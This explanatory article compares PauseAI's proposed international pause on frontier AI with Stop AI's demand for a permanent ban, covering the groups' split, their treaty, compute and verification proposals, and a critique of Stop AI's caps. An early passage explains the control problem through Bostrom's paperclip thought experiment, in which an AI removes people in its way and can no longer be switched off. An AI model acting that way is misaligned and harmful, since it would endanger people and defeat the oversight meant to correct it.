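# PauseAI and Stop AI: a temporary pause or a permanent ban on advanced AI

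## How the two groups began and why they split

PauseAI and Stop AI are activist groups that want companies to stop developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. It asks for an internationally agreed pause until developers can build advanced AI safely and keep it under democratic control. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, founded Stop AI in San Francisco in 2024 and it asks for a permanent ban. PauseAI campaigns within the law, while Stop AI uses non-violent civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, expecting the police to arrest them.

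Both groups fear AI that is smarter than people. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person, though definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that Stop AI (2025) quotes in a press release. In its own proposal to governments, Stop AI reserves the term for AI that is more intelligent and more productive than any one human in every domain. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Stop AI expects AGI to turn into superintelligence quickly, because AI research is itself intellectual work. An AI that did this research better than the best human could design a better AI, which could then design a better one, a loop usually called recursive self-improvement.

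The worry about extinction starts from the control problem: how to make a very capable AI reliably behave as people intend. Morgan (2026), in an article about the movement for the site UnHerd, explains it with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone instructs a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible. Even without malice, the AI would have a reason to remove people who got in the way, and if it were far more capable than they were, they could no longer switch it off or take back the instruction. Stop AI compares this to how humans have driven many less intelligent species extinct. Other people worry more that someone could deliberately use powerful AI to wage war or spread disease.

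People disagree about how likely any of this is. Morgan notes that in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publicly ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Stop AI's press release cites a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers and interprets the results as a 19% chance that AGI would cause human extinction. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), Remmelt Ellen, an organiser with the group, called asking people for their odds "a lousy epistemic process" and preferred to work through their reasons.

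### The letter of March 2023

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 spread these worries well beyond specialists. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The institute counts 31,810 signatures.

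The signatories made a narrow request and said explicitly that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general. Nine days later, the institute added in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that products already on the market could stay in use. The letter ends with the prospect of a "long AI summer" in which society enjoys the systems it already has.

Besides a six-month pause, the signatories called for developers to build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. The large companies carried on at full speed, as Morgan puts it. The activists who took up the cause asked for a halt that would last until this condition was met, however long that took.

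### PauseAI and PauseAI US

Meindertsma was the first of them to build an organisation. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023 and put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the risk. The group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. *Pause AI and Stop AI*, a Fortune magazine article by Goldman (2026), traces the group's name to the March letter and reports that the Future of Life Institute has become its largest single funder. PauseAI has since grown into a network of national chapters. Maxime Fournes is now its chief executive, and Meindertsma chairs the board.

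PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Its founder and executive director, Holly Elmore, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to work on wild animal welfare at a think tank. In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, she says that after the letter she saw an approach that nobody was trying. She began to protest in the street. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she recalls that her first protest was at a Meta building in San Francisco, against the company's practice of publishing its language models for anyone to use. Her second was one of seven held around the world before the British government's AI safety summit.

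PauseAI lists PauseAI US among its national organisations, but the two have different leaders and a different approach, according to a note at the top of a PauseAI post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. One reader replied that disclaimers would achieve little while the names stayed so similar, since the public would credit or blame both groups for whatever either did. That seems right, and the distinction matters to the story of the split, because most accounts say that "PauseAI" refused the future founders of Stop AI, whereas Elmore, of PauseAI US, says she turned them out.

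### The split of 2024

Before Stop AI existed, Kirchner ran social media accounts and protests under the name "No AGI". He had a background in mechanical and electrical engineering, had worked as an electrical technician and then a delivery driver, and had moved from Seattle to San Francisco. These details come from the Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and persistent critic of both groups.

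On 12 February 2024, No AGI and PauseAI US held a joint protest outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. A few dozen people came to protest OpenAI's decision, a month earlier, to delete a ban on military uses from its usage policy. Reports had since emerged that the company had taken on the Pentagon as a client. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* quotes both organisers on what they wanted. Elmore, of PauseAI US, wanted "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe." Kirchner, of No AGI, said "we really shouldn't be building AGI in the first place". He thought researchers should look instead at whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a human brain's workings on a computer, because it would keep human thought "at the forefront of intelligence".

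Kirchner also gave a reason unrelated to extinction. He described a "psychological threat" in which AGI does everything for everyone and people lose their jobs, and with them much of what gives their lives meaning. The protest announcement, a copy of which is on the Longterm Wiki, attributes the phrase to him and adds that the threat applies even if AGI does not kill anyone. This objection affects how long a halt should last, because proof that AGI was safe would meet the condition Elmore named but would not answer Kirchner's concern. Stop AI later included this idea in its proposal to governments, which states, in nearly the words Kirchner used that February, the belief that human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence.

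Reichstadter had worked as a jeweller for twenty years, had a degree in physics and mathematics, and had been breaking the law for other causes long before he took up AI. In April 2022 he went on hunger strike for two weeks outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County to draw attention to climate change. That June, after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States, he spent 28 hours on top of the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge in Washington. "Civil resistance works," he said in a video from the bridge. Photographs also show him chained to a security fence for the same cause. He told Morgan that he had first thought about the dangers of very powerful AI in college and that ChatGPT had made the fear concrete.

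According to Morgan, who draws on a long conversation with Reichstadter, Kirchner and Reichstadter met through PauseAI, and Reichstadter came to San Francisco in 2024. The two bonded over the idea of using civil resistance and direct action against AI companies. They formed Stop AI because PauseAI did not allow these tactics.

Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out," and attributed the split to disagreements over tactics. PauseAI US gave the same reason in a public statement in November 2025. The organisation said Stop AI was formed because its own leaders would not let the two men chain themselves to OpenAI's doors or obstruct people leaving the building, and that it had not worked with Stop AI since. It also described its rules for protests. Volunteers sign an agreement to stay non-violent and obey the law, and organisers check signs, turn away any that show blood, and assign one volunteer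 to make sure nobody blocks the pavement.

The two accounts differ on whether the founders walked out or Elmore expelled them. They agree on the cause, and that counts for a good deal, since neither side has much reason to flatter the other. Two smaller points are less tidy. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* derives Stop AI from the "No AGI" hashtag, which would make it partly a continuation of something Kirchner already had. And Stop AI's press release of July 2025 names a third co-founder, Derek Allen, whom most accounts leave out. (Neither Kirchner nor Reichstadter is still a member; the group says it removed both in 2025.)

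The break must have come between the joint protest in February and 12 September 2024, when, by Weiss-Blatt's account, Kirchner and Reichstadter blocked the road in front of OpenAI. The plan that Ellen published for a sit-in that October shows most clearly what they had wanted from PauseAI. The activists would barricade the office gate, let the police arrest them, and return on release to do it again until a court held them in custody. At trial they would plead the necessity defence, the claim that an illegal act was justified because it prevented a greater harm. Such tactics were incompatible with PauseAI, whose volunteers have promised to obey the law.

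### Duration or tactics?

Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, already disagreed with PauseAI about both how long a halt should last and how to get one. The disagreement about duration came first. In February 2024, standing next to Elmore, he said on the record that he wanted AGI never to exist. VentureBeat reported that PauseAI was open to AGI if developers could make it safe, while No AGI was not. There is less evidence that Reichstadter already disagreed about duration, because he spoke only about direct action when he told Morgan about leaving PauseAI.

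But the disagreement about duration did not cause the break. Elmore knew from the name of Kirchner's group that he wanted a permanent ban, and she organised a protest with him anyway. PauseAI US later said that protest met its standards on lawfulness and non-violence. She seems to have been willing to work with someone who wanted a permanent ban as long as he protested lawfully.

Kirchner presented the two demands as close to each other. In a 2024 press release that WIRED later quoted, he granted that PauseAI might look radical to people in technology, but said that it was not radical to the general public, "and neither is stopping AGI development altogether." Elmore's slogans also do not always include her condition. Goldman describes a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds up a sign that could have come from either group, reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI."

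Stop AI combined a demand for a permanent ban with blockades, but neither strictly requires the other. Its founders argued for accepting arrest by saying that a criminal record does not matter if everyone is about to die. That argument depends on urgency rather than on the belief that AGI can never be safe, and plenty of people in PauseAI share the urgency while keeping to the law.

### The label "anti-AI"

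Journalists often describe both groups as "anti-AI", a label PauseAI's members object to. When Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, published its guide to the protest groups in November 2025, PauseAI supporters complained in the comments that the label misrepresented them. One quoted the group's FAQ, in which PauseAI says that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists, that many work in AI development, and that many found it hard to accept that a technology they had been excited about might be an existential risk. Another supporter wrote that the group was "anti-AGI", which they called completely different, and that people who called it anti-AI were usually lobbyists for large technology companies. On 28 November Transformer amended the article to make clear that the groups do not all oppose every form of AI. Fortune still used the label in the headline of Goldman's article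 the following April.

The members have the stronger argument. PauseAI wants to halt the training of the most powerful general systems, and a person can hold that view while using a chatbot every day. The distinction also matters in practice. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it is easy to conflate people who ask for regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by violence. "Anti-AGI" is not quite accurate either, because it describes Kirchner's old group better than it describes Elmore, who would accept AGI once it was safe.

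The label is closer to accurate for Stop AI. In its proposal, the group answers the question of whether it wants to ban all AI with "Not necessarily, just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive." But in the same document it demands a ban on all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, which would take away most of what the public now uses AI for.

| | PauseAI | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Training of the most powerful general AI systems | AGI and superintelligence, along with existing general-purpose models at or above the level of GPT-4 |
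| Duration | Until developers can prove that frontier AI is safe and keep it under democratic control | Permanent |
| Tactics | Lawful protest and lobbying | Lawful protest, and civil disobedience such as blocking office doors, with acceptance of arrest |
| Belief about safety | Safe advanced AI may be possible, and nobody should build it before there is proof | No experiment can show that AGI will stay safe forever, so nobody should ever build it |

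## PauseAI's proposal for an international pause

In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) asks governments to pause training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The group argues that any country could start at once, and that the United States, or California alone, should do so because nearly all the leading companies are there. But it does not expect anyone to give up a competitive lead for long while rivals carry on, so most of its proposed measures are for a global treaty.

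### The treaty and the agency

Under the 2024 text, governments would negotiate the treaty at a summit like the one Britain hosted in 2023, and every member state of the United Nations would sign it. The treaty would set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The new agency would approve training runs above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The agency would also approve each model's release after independent testers had looked for dangerous capabilities, and hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research.

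One billion parameters is a low threshold. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion. The agency would therefore have to license a lot of ordinary AI work that falls well below the level at which the pause begins.

Nuclear inspections are a precedent for this kind of intrusion. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper on how such treaties might end, argues that governments agreed to unprecedented international control because they saw nuclear war as an unacceptable risk. Finke assumes that they would come to see AI in the same way, and points to the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which leading AI figures in the United States and China signed. The statement is much weaker evidence of governments' views than of scientists' and executives' views.

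PauseAI also lists two measures that would slow companies down without a treaty: a ban on training AI on copyrighted material, and liability for developers when someone uses their system to commit a crime.

### Which models the pause covers

Developers could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. A model counts as more powerful if it meets any one of three tests:

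- it has more than 10^12 parameters, which is a trillion;
- its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, a line that Stop AI also uses;
- its developers can expect its capabilities to exceed those of GPT-4.

Each of these tests would miss some models if used alone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That puts it over the computing limit, though it has fewer than half the parameters needed to exceed the first test's limit. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took only 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but it performs so well that Epoch's method of estimating computing from benchmark scores gives 1.5 × 10^25. Only the third test could stop a model like that. It is also the hardest to apply, and PauseAI concedes that nobody can easily predict a model's capabilities before training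 it.

The pause does not target narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. This exemption gives developers an incentive to call their systems narrow. In its own list of objections, *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI explains that it deliberately left "narrow" undefined and relies on the three tests instead. That closes the loophole, but it also means that a model built for a narrow purpose can count as general because of its size. For example, the video generators Sora and Veo are on Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, so they would count as general AI under PauseAI's tests.

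### When the pause would end

Under PauseAI's proposal, both safety and democratic control must be in place before the pause ends. A technical solution to the control problem would not be enough, because PauseAI considers a superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country to control.

PauseAI also accepts that the control problem may have no solution. "In that case, we should never allow training of such systems," PauseAI wrote in its 2024 text, and it kept the sentence in its February 2025 revision. The pause therefore has no maximum length. PauseAI contrasts this with the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter.

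The group is less definite about how anyone would know that the first condition had been met. In its list of objections, it wants a "good enough consensus" that people can develop aligned AI of any power, but elsewhere in the same list it wants development to resume when "provably safe AI" becomes possible. These are different standards, since scientists could reach a consensus without a proof.

Existing treaties offer little guidance on when to end a pause. Finke looked at agreements on arms and the environment, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They deal mainly with states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Finke also describes a trade-off between accuracy and verifiability. A condition for ending the pause should track the real danger, even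 though companies would work to satisfy its letter and other parties might want the restrictions to outlast the danger. It should also be clear to everyone when the condition has been met. The condition "until we know how to build them safely" is accurate but hard to verify.

Appointing a council of experts to decide would help, but governments might refuse to hand over the decision. Finke recommends that the treaty set up a new organisation at the start and run for a fixed period, after which the organisation would specify the conditions. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. PauseAI has moved some way towards this. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a 2026 review by the British chapter's organiser, gives the agency the job of deciding when developers can safely build more powerful systems.

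### Verification

Verification depends mostly on chips. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* puts the hardware for GPT-4 at 25,000 Nvidia chips costing about $10,000 each, or $250 million. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90% of modern AI chips. Governments could use these companies as choke points. PauseAI also lists ten methods for checking compliance, along with their weaknesses, from the research paper *Verification methods for international AI agreements*.

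| Method | What inspectors look for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Data centres in satellite and infrared images | Camouflage and underground sites |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from insiders | Insiders need access and the will to speak |
| Energy monitoring | Unusually high power use | Other heavy users can mask it |
| Customs data | Trade in AI hardware | Misses countries that make their own chips |
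| Financial intelligence | Large hardware purchases | Privacy and banking laws |
| Data centre inspections | Breaches of hardware limits | Invasive, and the host country must agree |
| Chip factory inspections | Breaches of production rules | Costly, and the host country must agree |
| AI developer inspections | Code, safety protocols and test records | Very invasive, and requires specialists |
| Chip location tracking | Where chips go | Owners can disable it or fake a location |
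| Chip-based reporting | Use beyond an authorised limit | Owners can modify the chip's software |

PauseAI also favours firmware (software built into a chip) that would require a licence for heavy use. It says this could be ready within a year.

The methods are most convincing when used together and against a country that has to import its chips. China is a harder case because, as PauseAI notes, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can already make AI chips without ASML's best machines, though with low yields and about three years behind. The most informative inspections also need the host country's consent, so a treaty would need China to join willingly.

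PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes a second route that needs no treaty. The group says the entire AI industry would pause if Nvidia, TSMC or ASML stopped work. This seems overstated, because companies could go on training models with the chips already in data centres.

PauseAI expects the hardware approach to become less effective as better chips and algorithms cut the cost of training. It foresees a time when someone could train a potential superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. For that time, it suggests limits on publishing algorithms that make training or running models more efficient, and on advances in hardware, including chip design, lithography and quantum computing. These limits would be far more intrusive than the pause, since they would restrict what scientists may publish and what the whole chip industry may develop. PauseAI asks only that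 governments consider them. The 2024 text compares the ban on publication to bans on illegal pornography, while PauseAI (2026) cites limits on dangerous biological research, which is a closer parallel.

### Changes since 2024

In February 2025, PauseAI (2025) revised its headline demand to a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems", which no longer mentioned GPT-4. The third test became an expected score above 86%, about what GPT-4 scored, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. This threshold is easier to check than "more powerful than GPT-4", but probably also easier to cheat, since a developer could train a model to do badly on one exam.

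PauseAI also removed the clause about every UN member signing, though it still wanted support from all countries. Three summits had produced nothing binding, and ordinary treaty talks are slow and prone to vetoes. The group now wanted a fast process that included the United States and China and that no single country could block. It did not explain how this would work, and it is hard to see how anyone could overrule either of those countries.

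In September 2025, PauseAI dropped the word "temporary" from its public statement. Some readers had taken the word as a prediction that the wait for safe AI would be short. The group said its position had not changed, and the clause about never allowing unsafe training supports this claim.

The April 2026 version defines "democratic control" more fully. A large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of any superhuman AI, even a safe one, and could object to the instructions or values that its developers had given it. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, countries that feared missing out on the benefits could then bargain for a share, and democracies could stop an authoritarian state from using the system to oppress its own people. The review adds that, once researchers had solved alignment, the agency would control any superhuman AI before its deployment and could use it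 to enforce the agreement. This is in tension with PauseAI's list of objections, in which PauseAI disowns proposals for a single central AI developer because they create a single point of failure. An agency with sole control of a superhuman AI would also be a single point of failure, and the coalition's veto would protect against this only if the agency obeyed it.

By March 2026 the PauseAI homepage led with the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter with more than 110,000 signatories. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely. These conditions are similar to PauseAI's, but the prohibition is much narrower than PauseAI's proposed pause, because a model can be much more powerful than GPT-4 without being superintelligent.

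### The GPT-4 line in 2026

GPT-4 was at the frontier when the Future of Life Institute set its limit there in March 2023. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so PauseAI's computing limit is about half of what GPT-4 used. By mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were probably below that level but could not rule out. The 33 came from twelve developers in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia.

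More models must be above PauseAI's limit at the end of 2026 than in mid-2025, and many of the newer ones are far above it. In early 2025, Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 22 times as much computing as GPT-4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. If the central projection is right, about as many models now exceed ten times PauseAI's limit as exceeded the limit itself in mid-2025.

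A pause at GPT-4's level would have frozen the frontier in 2023, but in 2026 it would set training back to a level reached more than three years earlier. The 2024 and 2025 texts do not require companies to delete existing models, but a company could not train a replacement for the one it sells, even a weaker one, without guaranteeing that it was safe. The rule would cover dozens of models at the very least, so describing it as a limit on "the most powerful general AI systems" is misleading.

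A low limit on computing has the advantage of leaving a safety margin. Finke points out that a cap would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep making models of the same size more capable. PauseAI similarly argues that pausing early leaves room for imperfect enforcement and for algorithmic breakthroughs that are hard to regulate. Raising the limit would make it easier to win support for the treaty but would reduce that margin. Epoch describes a similar dilemma in practice, concluding that regulators must either cope with a rapidly growing number of models or keep raising their thresholds.

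PauseAI UK leaves the details of enforcement to others, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has drafted a model treaty. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft sets a threshold for computing clusters at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which excludes most personal use. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by unanimous agreement, so each country could veto its decisions. PauseAI wanted to keep vetoes out of the treaty negotiations.

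### Would a pause backfire?

PauseAI concedes that if one country paused alone, a less cooperative one might build AGI first. Anthropic raised the same problem in June 2026. It thought a worldwide slowdown would probably be good but warned that if only one developer stopped, its rivals would race ahead, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). To address this, PauseAI proposes a treaty backed by economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military intervention. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also deny AI chips to countries that stayed out. Its annotations acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that North Korea did so after leaving it. A few such failures may be tolerable with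 nuclear weapons, but even one uncontrolled superintelligence might not be.

The answer works against a small country that depends on imported chips, but not against the United States or China, which nobody could easily force to comply. It also leaves a contradiction in PauseAI's position, because the group urges individual countries to pause immediately while its list of objections warns that a national pause might be worse than none.

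Secret development is more manageable, at least for now. PauseAI says that tracking chip sales would reveal some of it, and that groups other than states could not secretly gather enough resources to train an AGI until at least a decade after the large companies could. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* objects that nobody can verify frontier capability or recall knowledge once it has spread. But PauseAI would rely first on counting chips, which does not require measuring capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) judges that MIRI's version would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but adds that advances in AI could undermine it and that the political will does not yet exist.

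PauseAI has a weaker answer on progress below the cap. In a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is pausing AI possible*, one participant guessed that a strictly enforced limit on computing would slow AI by a factor of only two to four, and thought it misleading to call that a pause. Daniel Tan, writing on the same forum, objected that the demand dates from a time when progress came from bigger training runs, whereas developers increasingly get gains by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. PauseAI's two numerical limits, on size and training, would not restrict such gains. PauseAI supports restricting them too, but admits that software is much harder to trace than hardware.

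Ending a pause could also cause a sudden catch-up, a risk often called hardware overhang. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose's calculation that if the computing power a given sum buys keeps doubling every two and a half years, AI systems will run 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. If the pause ended all at once, developers could immediately train much more powerful models. The quantity of computing is growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that new global AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months, which would multiply it by 16 in three years. A pause would reduce demand for training chips, but companies would still want chips to run the models they already had.

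PauseAI replies that it would also pause relevant hardware improvements, and that nobody should lift the pause until safe AI is possible on the new hardware. This reply works if the pause ends as planned. The agency could even approve larger runs gradually, much as Finke proposes raising the computing limit in steps. But if the treaty collapses because a new government withdraws, a ban on hardware research would offer little protection, since factories could have spent the whole pause making more chips of existing designs.

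Some researchers also think they need to study more powerful models to learn how to make them safe. PauseAI would let the agency approve training runs for this purpose if their safety could be assured. This condition is close to circular, because researchers would be doing the runs to learn how to assure safety. As a fallback, PauseAI proposes using other technologies to increase human intelligence.

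The power to approve exceptions also creates a political risk. A commenter on PauseAI's post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* imagined AI companies setting up a sham self-regulatory body, getting it a role in deciding which research to allow, and then blocking competitors while continuing their own work. The commenter compared this to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created to restrain the railways but which the railways may have used against competitors. In reply, a PauseAI representative called co-option a real threat and proposed to guard against it with careful policy drafting and a demand clear enough that supporters would notice if anyone changed it. The drafting would have to start with the agency, since neither the 2024 nor the 2025 proposal specifies who would sit on it or how they would vote.

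## Stop AI's proposal for a permanent ban

Stop AI asks for a permanent halt, which avoids the question of who should end it. The group wrote its proposal to governments in August 2024, two weeks before its founders first blocked the road outside OpenAI, and edited it in February 2025. The proposal contains seven demands, some about human extinction and others about insurance claims. The group worked out some of them much more carefully than others.

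### What governments would have to do

Stop AI's central demand is that governments make companies stop all work on general-purpose AI and destroy existing general-purpose models, and never let anyone build such models again. The group counts a model as general-purpose if it is at least as capable as GPT-4. It drew the line there because GPT-4 can do tasks in many fields, including tasks nobody specifically programmed it to do, and the group thinks a model with this ability could in principle learn to automate AI research. In 2026 this definition covers practically every chatbot people use.

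Destroying models goes well beyond what others who fear extinction ask for. PauseAI's proposals of 2024 and 2025 do not require companies to delete anything, and Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to keep current, safe applications available. Destruction is also hard to carry out. A government can order OpenAI to delete GPT-4, but Meta has let the public download its Llama models, and nobody knows where all the copies are. Stop AI would ban the open-source release of large models, but that would not remove the copies people already have.

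Companies that only build general-purpose AI, such as OpenAI, would have to disband. Companies with a division that builds it would have to close that division, so Google would lose the people who make its Gemini models. Governments would also track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and cut off any company that tried to build a banned model. This is close to PauseAI's plan for chips, but Stop AI covers it in two sentences and does not explain how inspectors would track the hardware.

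Stop AI also wants a new U.S. federal agency devoted solely to protecting Americans from AI. Its members could not profit from AI, and they would have to understand it at an expert level without help from AI companies. The group complains that officials are often novices who cannot keep up with what the companies release. These would be sensible rules for any regulator, but the rule Stop AI considers most important is that every member must believe nobody can solve the control problem. Otherwise, it says, the agency would fail to take the steps that a permanent ban requires.

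The rule makes more sense as protection against a change of mind than as an aid to enforcement, since a tax inspector can collect a tax without believing in it. PauseAI's British chapter wants an agency to decide when developers can safely build more powerful systems, whereas Stop AI wants one whose members have already concluded that they never can. A member who found good evidence that AI could be controlled would have to ignore it or resign. The rule would also make recruitment difficult, because many people with the required expertise regard the control problem as unsolved rather than unsolvable.

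### Jobs, fakes and polls

Several demands deal with harm that AI already does. The government would have to ban the use of an AI tool for a given purpose if most people in a profession voted against that use to preserve their jobs. Stop AI wants every profession to unionise so that it can hold such votes. The rule would apply to narrow tools as well as general ones, so radiologists, but not their patients, could vote to ban the use of a program that found more tumours than radiologists did.

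The group also wants a complete ban on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and wants governments to destroy all such material that already exists, "everywhere". It cites faked statements by politicians, scams, pornography that uses the faces of children or non-consenting adults, and models that copy the work of writers, actors and artists. But Stop AI undermines the demand by warning readers that they cannot tell whether an AI wrote the proposal. If people cannot recognise AI-generated text, officials cannot find and destroy it. A ban on the programs that produce it would be easier to enforce, and the group's demand to destroy general-purpose models already covers most of those programs.

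Other clauses would ban the use of AI in mass surveillance and censorship, and in any field where biased training data makes it do more harm than good. Stop AI's example is an insurer whose system wrongly refuses claims because of a customer's race, age or sex. Governments would also have to ensure that AI never infringes the rights to vote, assemble and speak freely. People who don't believe AI could cause extinction could still support most of these measures.

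Finally, Stop AI asks governments to listen to the public, which it says already wants AI development to stop. It cites American polls conducted in 2023 by the AI Policy Institute, a research group, in which 82% of respondents did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, 72% wanted development to slow down, and 63% wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. None of these figures shows majority support for stopping AI development, since a person who wants to prevent superintelligence may still want to keep existing models such as GPT-4.

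### Two limits on computing

Stop AI quantifies its central demand with two compute caps on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections. It wants governments to immediately destroy any network trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and ban new ones. PauseAI uses the same threshold.

The group expects this cap to become obsolete as better algorithms achieve the same results with less computing. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019, halving about every 16 months.

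Stop AI wants a cap of 10^12 FLOP, ten trillion times lower than 10^25, to stay ahead of such improvements. At the rate Hernandez and Brown measured for image recognition, algorithms would need about 43 halvings, or 58 years, to close that gap. Algorithms for language models may well improve faster. Even so, a cap only a thousand times lower than 10^25 would give about 13 years of protection at the measured rate, so worry about algorithms does not by itself explain such a low cap.

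Old neural networks show roughly what a cap of 10^12 FLOP would allow. The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of each network's training compute divided by the cap.

| Network | Year | Task | Training FLOP | Multiple of the 10^12 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetTalk | 1987 | Pronouncing written English | 2.8 × 10^10 | 0.03 |
| AT&T digit reader | 1989 | Reading handwritten digits | 1.8 × 10^11 | 0.18 |
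| TD-Gammon | 1992 | Playing backgammon | 1.8 × 10^13 | 18 |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | Reading handwritten digits | 2.8 × 10^12 | 2.8 |
| AlexNet | 2012 | Classifying photographs | 4.7 × 10^17 | 470,000 |
| U-Net | 2015 | Outlining cells in medical images | 5.1 × 10^16 | 51,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | General-purpose | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 trillion |

LeNet-5, which only recognises single characters, would be illegal, but only narrowly. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that papers often do not report how much computing a model took, so Epoch has to work it out from other details. If its figure for LeNet-5 is three times too high, the model would be legal. AlexNet would be over the cap even allowing for any plausible error. Training an equally good classifier with the more efficient methods of 2019 would still take about 10^16 FLOP, or ten thousand times the cap.

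AlexNet is not unusually large. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) gives a range of 7 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP for ordinary-sized models from 2010 to 2022. The bottom of that range is 700 times the cap. The cap would ban nearly every neural network that anyone has put to serious use since 2010, although Stop AI says it would allow "some innovation" in tools for particular fields. It would ban U-Net, the kind of medical tool that PauseAI exempts.

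Stop AI says governments should slowly phase out systems above the lower cap, to prevent infrastructure from collapsing. It then says a swift phase-out would be better, because collapse is better than extinction. These two statements are hard to reconcile, but the group seems to prefer the swift phase-out.

Enforcement would be a problem too. A single modern AI chip can approach 10^15 operations a second, and at that rate it would reach Stop AI's cap of 10^12 operations in about a thousandth of a second. An ordinary laptop would reach it in seconds. MIRI's draft treaty sets its threshold high enough to exclude most personal computers. To enforce Stop AI's cap, inspectors would have to know what people were doing on all personal computers, which fits poorly with the group's opposition to mass surveillance.

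### The comparison with Watson

The figure of 10^12 may come from confusing speed with total computation. Stop AI calls its cap "1 teraFLOP" and says that this is similar in power to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 "with 80 teraFLOPs". Even at face value, the two numbers differ by a factor of 80. More importantly, Watson's figure is a speed, 80 trillion operations per second, while the cap is a total number of operations.

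Multiplying a computer's speed by its running time gives the total number of operations it performs. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) measures training runs this way, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. At full speed, Watson would use up Stop AI's entire allowance in an eightieth of a second. In a day it would perform about 6.9 × 10^18 operations, enough to train AlexNet nearly 15 times.

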